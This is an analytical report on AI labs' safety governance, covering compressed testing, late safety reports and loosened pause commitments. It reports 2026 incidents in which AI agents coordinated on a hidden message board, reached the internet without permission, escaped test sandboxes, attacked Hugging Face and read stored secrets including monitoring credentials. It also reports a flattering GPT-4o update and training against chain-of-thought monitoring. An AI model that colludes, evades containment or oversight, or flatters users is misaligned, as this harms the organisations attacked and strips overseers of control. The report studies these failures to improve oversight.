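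KTVU's *Live updates* reports that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, so the verdict does not settle who told the truth about GPT-4 Turbo.

The board eventually acted on some of this. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the India test as one of the red flags that led directors to fire Altman in November 2023. Staff and Microsoft pushed for his return, and he was back within days. The directors had the formal power to remove a chief executive they distrusted, but using it threatened to break up the company, and Altman's supporters overruled them with little difficulty.

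### One week for GPT-4o

By the spring of 2024, OpenAI had a new safety control, a set of tests for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. GPT-4o was the first major model to go through them. OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May, and the testers fitted the evaluations into one week.

Three people familiar with the matter told the *Washington Post* that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, according to the report, which the Sun Journal carried.

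OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners, though she recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A representative of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, conceded more. He said a week had been enough to complete them but agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" and that it was "just not the best way to do it". Both sides therefore agree that the schedule was tight, though they disagree about whether the tests suffered. Their agreement makes this the best-supported case of a compressed testing schedule.

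The party is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies book events in advance and many of the employees who complained had also expected the model to pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* offers a related explanation, that managers may have thought fears about current AI models were exaggerated. If so, they could have shortened the tests without believing that they were trading safety for money.

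In April, OpenAI's preparedness representative had also agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. For several weeks before the tests, the team did practice runs and arranged for human evaluators in different cities to be ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

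The fallback was a sensible design because it made stopping the new version much easier. A tester who found a problem would not have had to ask the company to cancel the launch. But the plan could only work if the tests found the problem within the week and someone had time to understand the results. The team had to warn OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time for its analysis. The launch date therefore left both testers and reviewers short of time, and extra evaluators could do little to help the reviewers.

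OpenAI did initially hold back some of the product's multimedia features for further safety work, and The Decoder reports that it postponed the voice feature to the autumn. Held also said that OpenAI had committed to giving the process more time in future.

Other staff criticised OpenAI around the same time. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team on long-term AI safety, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February, described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates. He left before the GPT-4o tests, so his comment is evidence about earlier launches.

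None of this shows that an extra week would have changed the decision. The Indian Express reports in *'Grok hasn't driven anyone to suicide, ChatGPT has'* that several lawsuits now allege that ChatGPT's manipulative conversation contributed to users' mental health problems and suicides. This is a different kind of harm from the catastrophes the 2024 tests were meant to detect, so even a month of the same tests might have missed it.

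### Can automated tests replace months of testing?

Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* summarises an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models. Some testers had less than a week for o3, which OpenAI was about to release, whereas testers of GPT-4 had had up to six months. One person familiar with the o3 tests said that OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology mattered less, and that demand now made the company want to release models faster.

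This is a second case of shortened safety testing, and it came a year after OpenAI promised to allow more time. The sources were anonymous, but OpenAI's response supports their central claim that it spent less time on testing. The company said that automating some of its tests had let it spend less time on them, and that it had tested its models and reduced their catastrophic risks.

The reply is plausible for tests that already exist. Once a company has a set of questions about dangerous chemistry, for example, and a reliable way to mark the answers, software can run them all overnight. The GPT-4 testers started with much less. The comparison with six months is also based on calendar time, not hours of work. According to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023), about 50 academics and other experts tested GPT-4 over that period, and some may have spent only a few days on it.

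But much of what those experts did was open-ended exploration. Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, used GPT-4 to suggest a new nerve agent and gave the model extra tools, such as access to scientific papers. Another GPT-4 tester, Nathan Labenz, published OpenAI's instructions, which encouraged testers to look beyond existing uses of the technology. Most of the OpenAI testers Sherwood News interviewed considered the process robust. That is good evidence in the company's favour, but it concerns open-ended testing, which takes the longest to do.

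One source told the *Financial Times* that testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into the process. An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose that testers are equally likely to find a certain flaw on any given day, and that it takes them 60 days on average. The chance that they find it within t days is then

1 − e^(−t/60).

Six months of testing (180 days) finds the flaw 95% of the time, and five days finds it 8% of the time. If automation makes each day ten times as productive, five days of testing equal 50 days without it, and the chance of finding the flaw rises to 57%. Automation would have to make testers 36 times as productive for five days to match six months. Such a gain is easy to imagine when testers run through a fixed list of questions, but much harder to believe when they are looking for a flaw nobody has thought of yet.

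Later models benefit from earlier discoveries, because a flaw that took two months to find in GPT-4 can become a ten-minute check for its successor. The automation argument is therefore strongest for a small update to a familiar model and weakest for a model with new abilities, which o3 was closer to being. Automated evaluations can also be dangerous. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did so during a cybersecurity evaluation.

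OpenAI's claim that automation makes up for the lost months of testing is reasonable for part of the testing but unproven for the rest. OpenAI could test the claim by continuing the longer evaluation after a release and publishing anything the shorter one missed. If this revealed nothing new for several models in a row, the shorter schedule would look adequate.

### When the numbers look good

In the same month, OpenAI made a mistake when it faced no obvious deadline. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and it began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI acknowledged that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users looked good. OpenAI went with those results and later called this the wrong decision.

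This counts as a mild override, since the testers seem to have expressed unease without formally demanding a delay. OpenAI's admission is strong evidence that testers warned the company and that it launched anyway, but weaker evidence of why it did.

The case fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory about measurable and unmeasurable work better than it fits the race theory. The people deciding had figures that supported the update, while the testers had only a feeling that something was wrong. No launch test looked specifically for flattery, so nobody could turn that feeling into a score. The user trial probably made things worse, since people often enjoy flattery at first, and the fault that worried the testers may have helped the update do well.

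The case is also evidence against relying on automation alone, because human testers noticed something that the evaluations had missed. OpenAI said that it would in future be willing to block a launch over such qualitative concerns, even when the measurements looked good. That promise expands the grounds for stopping a launch, but it does not give the testers the power to stop one themselves.

### Safety reports that came late

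Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reports that about two weeks later, Google still had not published a model card, which describes a model's safety tests and limitations. Google had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to publish such reports for all major new models more powerful than the current state of the art. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct and at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

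Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn's article doesn't contradict the claim about testing, so the missing card is evidence only that Google put the launch ahead of publication. The passages they quote from the pledge set no date for the report, so Google could argue that publishing it late didn't break the pledge. Of the five patterns, bypass fits best, because Google launched before completing a step it had promised.

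While the model card was missing, outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested Gemini for months or for days. Google also did not say whether it had given the model to the British or American government institutes that test AI systems. Andrew Strait, a former Google DeepMind ethics and policy researcher, had told the *Washington Post* a year earlier that outsiders had "no meaningful assurances" that companies were following their internal policies.

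Like Google, OpenAI was late with a safety report. It published its report on Deep Research, a tool that carries out long online research tasks, weeks after releasing the tool. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy organisation, told Nolan and Kahn that companies which could not meet even these basic commitments were releasing models too quickly. His explanation is plausible, because staff have to write the report when they are busiest with the launch, but he was judging from outside the companies.

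A company can also decide that a model needs no new report. OpenAI's policy, quoted in a CyberScoop article on security researchers' concerns about GPT-4.1, concentrates on deployments with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks an existing report does not already cover. Spending less effort on minor models makes sense, but someone has to judge what a model can plausibly do before the full tests have taken place. A product team that wants to avoid a delay has an incentive to argue that its model is minor.

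The evidence about Meta and xAI, Musk's AI company, is much thinner. Critics told Nolan and Kahn that Meta's safety report on its Llama 4 models was too short and lacked detail. That complaint is about disclosure and does not establish that Meta overruled its reviewers. At the Musk trial, former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell conceded that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, but TechCrunch notes that she called this her "speculative opinion". In January 2026, users flooded the social network X with non-consensual nude images they had made with xAI's Grok, and European and Californian authorities opened investigations. The images show that Grok's safeguards failed, but only xAI's internal records or staff could establish whether a reviewer had warned of the problem or been given any time to look for it.

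## Did haste or unclear authority let the 2026 AI agent incidents happen?

The incidents of 2026 mostly happened inside tests, so they fit less easily with the idea that launch dates undermine safety controls. In July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed break-ins by their own models. OpenAI has published a dated account of what its staff noticed beforehand, so readers can check each decision for signs of haste or missing authority. Based on that account, poor visibility and confused responsibility explain more than haste does, although haste may have contributed to the poor visibility.

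### Eight weeks of decisions at OpenAI

At five points, OpenAI's staff learned or decided something that could have ended the matter. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date (2026) | What staff knew | What they did | What OpenAI has not explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw forbidden internet access | No reported action | Which team it was, whom it told, and whether it could stop the work |
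| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop | Who made the final decision, and why |
| 5 July | Responders found an administrator-level break-in on an internal service | They took the service offline and rebuilt it | Why the earlier observations had not reached the leaders in charge |
| 7 July | Those leaders did not know about the message board | Cybersecurity tests resumed | Who approved the restart |
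| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later | Whether anyone could have stopped them sooner |

On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note on a shared internal service, asking other agents for a file. The agents were supposed to work separately, but over the following weeks they turned the service into a message board. By 26 May some had also reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed the message board and the internet access at around that time. If the team told someone senior, its warning went unanswered. If it told nobody, leaders had no warning to respond to, and the failure was in whatever was supposed to make staff report such things.

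The inaction mattered because OpenAI kept training models while the message board was in use. The agents that set up a new board in July ran on a research model from that period. When OpenAI later searched the records of one training run behind the model, it found that serious cases of unauthorised messaging rose sharply as the run progressed. Stopping in May might therefore have changed the model's behaviour, as well as closing the leak.

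A month later, responders traced a security alert to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. They also found the message board. OpenAI writes that on-call staff "advised" that the test did not need to stop, while Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they "determined" this. OpenAI's wording would mean that the decision belonged to someone else, whom it has not identified, while Axios' would mean that the staff had the authority to stop the test themselves and saw no reason to use it.

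Stopping that run would probably not have prevented the breach, because the agents that reached Hugging Face got out in later runs, through a different flaw. Stopping it on 27 June would have helped only if it had led someone to ask why the agents were cooperating.

The agents' activity crashed the internal service late on 4 July. The next day, responders found the break-in and opened a security incident. They had a rebuilt version of the service online about five and a half hours later. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

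OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders responsible for the 5 July response did not know about the message board or see why the messages mattered. OpenAI's responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen activity on it in May, but this information had not reached those leaders. Rebuilding the service had also wiped the board, so anyone who inspected the new version before the restart would probably have seen a clean system.

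The restart may have been the most important of the five decisions, because the breach arose from the tests that resumed that day. Two days is a short time to understand a break-in, so the speed is consistent with haste, but it is equally consistent with a team that thought it had found and fixed a software bug. Many other research projects used the same service, so responders had a reason to restore it quickly even without a launch date.

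OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had got in, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload using that family of models was shut down, but they later found one more and shut it down on 29 July.

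The biggest gap in this account is the staff's reasoning. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report contains essentially none. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, carried out an outside review, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. That period begins on the day the tests resumed, so it leaves out the human decisions of May, June and 5 July.

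OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In its blog post of the same day, it goes further and concedes that someone fell short, writing that the signals "should have" done so.

### What two employees had asked for

The best evidence for haste comes from The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the breach, two employees emailed top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response. In the full article, which DT Next carried, the employees also describe months of similar questions that managers dismissed or acted on too slowly.

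Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He also recognised "a need to move faster" on security. In the quoted reply, he did not dispute the emails.

Reporters saw the emails, so it is fairly safe to conclude that staff gave the warning and that executives responded by citing the release schedule. The emails do not establish that the schedule caused the breach. The article does not give the emails' dates, name the executives who replied or identify the tests. The *New York Times* is suing OpenAI over copyright, as it discloses in the article.

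The employees' complaint matches a gap that OpenAI later admitted. The company already had software that read its models' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The software covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the tests from which the agents escaped. When OpenAI replayed the incident through its newer monitoring, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, according to Business Today. The older software might have been slower, but even an alert a full day later would have come before the breach.

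If executives refused better monitoring to save time, haste helps explain the poor visibility. Showing this would require evidence that the employees' request covered these tests, or that extending the monitoring to them would have delayed a release.

A release deadline also doesn't readily explain most of the damage, because the model that did most of it was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product that Fortune (2026) described in late July as newly released, so its tests may well have had a deadline. The prototype's tests could still have had a research schedule, since a company racing its competitors also wants experimental results quickly, but OpenAI has not described one.

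OpenAI also reacted badly to security warnings that didn't threaten a launch. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI they had found a way into its systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose a user's private chats. His report sat in the official system until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly.

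Fixing this kind of bug rarely delays a model, so these cases suggest that OpenAI paid too little attention to security in general, whether or not it faced a deadline. Several years of competition may also have caused this inattention. Joshua Saxe of the security firm Abundant Security told the *New York Times* that he would expect security like OpenAI's from a research lab that had grown very fast and concentrated on beating its competitors.

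### Who could have stopped the tests?

After the incident, OpenAI promised to clarify decision rights for misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The decisions it listed include pausing the activity, isolating systems and approving a restart. A company that promises to clarify these things probably did not have clear answers to them in July, so the promise comes close to an admission. (OpenAI has since written firmer rules for escalating alerts.)

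Part of the confusion was about what kind of problem this was. OpenAI says its agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incidents, and that responding to it can require several specialist teams. The security team treated the 5 July incident as a break-in, removing credentials, blocking the weakness and telling the software's maker. Those steps make sense against a human intruder, but OpenAI was about to run the agents again, so it also needed to know why its models were behaving this way. The researchers who trained the models were best placed to answer that.

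Responsibility was also divided among OpenAI's leaders. Employees told the *New York Times* that Stuckey and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made many day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. This is consistent with Altman's recollection, reported in Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026), that he learned how serious the incident was from a member of the security team, who wrote that he had never seen anything like it. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was reviewing the incident with oversight from its Safety and Security Committee. The company has not said whether the committee heard about the earlier signs.

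Some rules were still unsettled during the investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that internal policies were "being developed in real time". All three worked on safety at OpenAI until it dismissed them in the autumn of 2026, and Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation. They were defending their own dealings with outsiders, so the letter is only indirect evidence about who could stop a test. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

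Clear authority to stop a run would have mattered only if someone had wanted to use it, and there is no public evidence that anyone asked to stop a run before 19 July and was refused. The two employees who emailed executives wanted better monitoring. The on-call staff in June thought the test could continue, so a written right to stop it would not have changed their advice.

Clearer responsibility would have helped more with gathering the evidence. One person in charge of unexpected agent behaviour might have connected the May observation, the June alert and the July break-in. Requiring someone who understood the models to agree to the restart would also have helped. As in Aghion and Tirole's theory, the leaders of the July response had formal authority but lacked the information to use it well.

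### Tests that nobody was watching

Anthropic's incidents are a useful comparison because the company's explanation does not involve a deadline. In four incidents, Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during hacking exercises built by an outside partner. The models had been told they had no internet access, but the partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to check its own records. In August it found the fourth, which dated from January. Anthropic counts seven runs in all, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work by the model, so the models worked for at least 70 hours in total without anyone stopping them.

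Enforcement authority was of little use here because people can't stop a run they don't know is going wrong. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It had monitored some high-risk tests live, but it generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. Either Anthropic or its partner could have checked the connection before each run. Anthropic now asks its partners to do so, but it has not said whose job it was before.

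Incentives alone don't easily explain the failure, because Anthropic was spending heavily on security that spring. In early April its security team started a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Despite these resources and this priority, the effort missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". A plausible reason is that staff concentrated on protecting systems they thought of as their own.

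Haste did cause problems in Anthropic's disclosure, even though the company was hurrying in order to be open. To report quickly, it relied on an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts, which missed the set containing the fourth incident. It also said at first that the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly described the internet as a simulation. After a longer study, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief and that their behaviour was misaligned. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

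Most of this information comes from Anthropic itself. METR has agreed to investigate for an initial eight weeks, and Anthropic will let it interview employees and read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. That access would let METR examine the decisions that came before a breach, which it mostly could not do in its review of the Hugging Face incident.

A correctly configured test can also go wrong. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took unauthorised actions there. The difficulty was keeping the model within its task.

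Google and Meta have made similar disclosures. According to the *New York Times*, their models also escaped from tests and attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge. This adds to the evidence for poor visibility. But little is public about what staff at either company saw or decided, so we can't tell from these two cases whether anyone was rushing.

### Did OpenAI underestimate its models?

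OpenAI had tested the sandbox before the incident and believed it would contain the agents. The agents escaped by using previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents mounting an unauthorised attack. By this account, staff chose reasonable protection for the models they thought they had, but the models were better at hacking than anyone expected.

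OpenAI was running the test to find out how well the models could hack. Testers must choose the containment before seeing the result, so the safe assumption is that the model may do better than expected. The same reasoning applies to risk thresholds. Some AI safety experts told Fortune in July that the models might already have entered the risk category in which OpenAI's policy called for a pause in development. If they were right, OpenAI had missed the crossing of a threshold as well as an escape. But they were judging from outside the company, within days of the first disclosure.

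Underestimation of the agents explains the events of May better than those of July. In May a team saw odd behaviour with no known victim. By 5 July responders had evidence of an administrator-level break-in during a hacking test, so they knew a good deal about what the agents could do. If the leaders still underestimated the agents on 7 July, poor visibility was part of the reason, because nobody had shown them the rest of the evidence.

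California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that the attack was foreseeable from the start. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reports his allegation that OpenAI chose to run models it knew were dangerous in a flawed test environment, without adequate oversight. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it admitted to investigators. If many of those incidents were serious and happened before July, OpenAI's surprise would be hard to believe, but the total alone doesn't show when they happened or how serious they were.

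Altman rejects the attorney general's description but says he wishes the incident had not happened. Infobae reports that he defended "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing AI systems in stages because some risks appear only in real use. That argument is reasonable for products but fits poorly here, because the breach came from an internal test and mainly involved a model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

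### A check that nobody owned

Another of Anthropic's failures involved model training rather than a break-in. Developers read a model's chain of thought to see whether the model is planning something harmful. This works best if training does not reward or punish what the model writes there. Otherwise, the model could learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while behaving the same way. Anthropic therefore tries to hide the chain of thought from the software that scores its models during training.

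Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* documents several cases in which Anthropic failed to hide a model's chain of thought from the scoring software used in training. This happened in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same technical error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6. The scoring process also saw the reasoning of a still earlier model, Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether avoiding this was a priority.

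Redwood guesses, in what it calls wild speculation, that many groups were building training environments in parallel and nobody was directly responsible for making sure they all avoided the mistake. Its estimate of the effort needed makes this guess more plausible. Redwood thinks noticing the error should have taken one person a few hours, and a fairly reliable process for preventing it should have taken a couple of person-weeks.

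One of Redwood's suggestions is to inspect 100 random samples of what the scoring software receives. If 8% of samples are faulty and each draw is independent, the chance of finding at least one faulty sample is

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰,

which is more than 99.9%. At a fault rate of 0.01%, the same inspection would find the problem only about 1% of the time, so the smaller error needed an automated check.

Cost alone does not easily explain the missing check, since two weeks of one person's work is trivial beside the cost of training a leading model. Anthropic would probably have paid for the check if someone had been in charge of it. It may also have cared less about this control than about others. Redwood notes that Anthropic did not rely much on the chain of thought in its formal risk assessments. Redwood also does not consider these errors typical of the company's safety work.

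The pace of work still played a part. Anthropic says that by the spring of 2026 it was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. People had to judge the environments that the software flagged, and they could not keep up. Reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. This is close to compression, though no one moved a deadline, because the volume of work outgrew the existing checks.

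Someone at Anthropic had the power to stop this work. In April, the company froze changes to its production training environments for roughly a month, rebuilt its review process and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. The errors had already affected several models before the freeze.

OpenAI seems to have avoided this mistake, despite its trouble with containment. Redwood has heard second-hand that some people there work hard to keep checking that training does not affect the chain of thought. The two companies compete for the same customers, so commercial pressure alone does not easily explain why OpenAI did better on this control. It may have done better because a group of people treated the check as their job.

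## Do AI companies keep safety commitments that become costly?

Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have loosened published rules that could have forced them to stop work. Both companies have also paused training or held back models even though doing so put them at some disadvantage. These actions would be consistent if the companies' leaders are willing to stop when they judge it right but don't want to be bound by a rule.

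### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy divided models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required protections. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced the necessary safety procedures.

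Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. Semafor describes the old rule as a binary trigger and the new approach as more flexible. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Suppose tests show that Anthropic's next model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and the safeguards need two more months of work. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to wait, whatever its competitors were doing. Under the new policy, if a rival is only a month behind, Anthropic can proceed without waiting as long as it analyses and explains the risk. Anthropic itself also judges whether its lead is significant.

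Anthropic openly cited competition as a reason for narrowing its safety pledge. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). According to Firstpost, the company also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

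This argument can be right, depending on how careful the rivals are. Suppose Anthropic and one rival each have a 50% chance of being first to build a very powerful model. Anthropic's model would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster and the rival's a 30% chance, so the overall risk is 20%. If a pause cut the risk from Anthropic's model to 5% but also cut its chance of being first to 30%, the overall risk would rise to 22.5%. If the rival's model had only a 15% chance of causing a disaster, the same pause would lower the overall risk from 12.5% to 12%.

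The case for dropping the pledge is good if Anthropic's rivals are much more careless and wouldn't slow down even if Anthropic did. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of either condition. If every leading developer believes it is the careful one, they can all use this argument, and none will pause.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some conclude that safety commitments from any AI company are worthless. Others expect Anthropic to keep making some effort, as long as it doesn't interfere much with business plans.

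In the terms used here, the change was an amendment. Anthropic announced it, gave its reasons and published the new text, which is better than quietly ignoring the old promise. Anthropic also says the new version makes its decisions more transparent and accountable. But the old pledge was valuable because it applied when stopping would hurt the company. Semafor quotes an Anthropic board member who wrote that the company was moving away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens when he heard them. Anthropic said it removed the pledge because of competitive pressure, which was the most predictable reason for wanting to break it.

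### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. Version 2, from April 2025, added an exception under which OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI set four conditions for making the adjustment. It would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

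These conditions make the clause narrower than Anthropic's change. OpenAI's requirements stay in force until a rival has released something dangerous, whereas Anthropic can consider a rival that is close behind. The public acknowledgement would also give critics a chance to object.

The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds. Once one dangerous system is on the market, a second may add little to the total danger, so OpenAI could meet the condition while releasing a model that it would once have held back. The clause could also let the least careful developer lower the standard for other companies. Suppose safeguards run on a scale from 0 to 100, OpenAI's are at 90, and a rival releases a model with safeguards at 40. OpenAI could drop to 45 and still be more protective than the rival. Other companies with similar clauses could then do the same.

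Fortune reports that in 2025 critics objected to the clause and to OpenAI's decision to make its disinformation tests voluntary. But the better evidence so far about OpenAI's conduct, at least in cybersecurity, is that it tightened its requirements when its Astra model approached the Critical level in August 2026.

### Computing power and staff for safety

A company can also promise resources for safety work. In July 2023, OpenAI created its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years.

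In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, to be used over four years. Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* in May 2024 that the team never received close to that amount, and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. His sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, the team's co-leader, had written publicly that it was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team that month, less than a year after making the promise.

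The pledge was probably smaller than it sounded. On one reading, OpenAI could spread the 20% evenly over four years, giving the team 5% a year of the computing power it had in 2023. If OpenAI's total supply tripled every year, that would be less than 2% of the supply in 2024 and about half a percent in 2025. OpenAI published no yearly amounts, so in the first year it could have said that the computing power would come later, and outsiders could not have shown that it was behind. The team itself had no way to make OpenAI provide its share.

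The reported closing of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which OpenAI denies, is harder to interpret. A correction in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) shows which facts are disputed and which are agreed. The *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its report, but it and OpenAI agree that senior staff are in charge of separate subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says these leaders report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

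The team's previous leader, Dylan Scandinaro, moved after about five months to work on self-improving AI systems. OpenAI described the reorganisation as streamlining ahead of its stock market listing. The arrangement could weaken safety reviews, because people inside the product teams may find it harder to object to a launch. But The Next Web also points out that warnings filed with a central risk team can be ignored, and that specialists who work alongside the engineers may understand the models better.

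The next difficult release was a reasonable test of the new structure. Within two months, OpenAI shelved a finished model on safety grounds, and Jain explained why. This suggests that someone at OpenAI could still hold back a product after the reorganisation, though it doesn't show whether the old structure would have done better or worse.

### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI paused several kinds of work after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in research clusters if the models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to check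 how the models behaved.

The other cause of the pause was Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. A Critical rating brings duties during development, so a written rule gave OpenAI a reason to hold back. But OpenAI cites the Hugging Face incident and Astra together, so it is impossible to say how long the pause would have lasted with only one of them. OpenAI also acknowledged that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework.

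The hold on Astra was fairly short. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold when it made that announcement. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

OpenAI published evidence that Astra had better safeguards than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, while Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also built tests from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach, and gave the models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. These are large improvements, although some of the alignment work behind them had begun long before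 the pause. However, OpenAI ran the tests itself, decided that the results were good enough and stood to gain from the release. The framework has no fixed pass mark that others could have used to check that decision.

Under OpenAI's August changes, monitoring pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, on-call staff had reviewed suspicious activity and advised that a test could continue. Uncertainty is now a reason to stop, which makes a pause much easier for a junior employee to justify.

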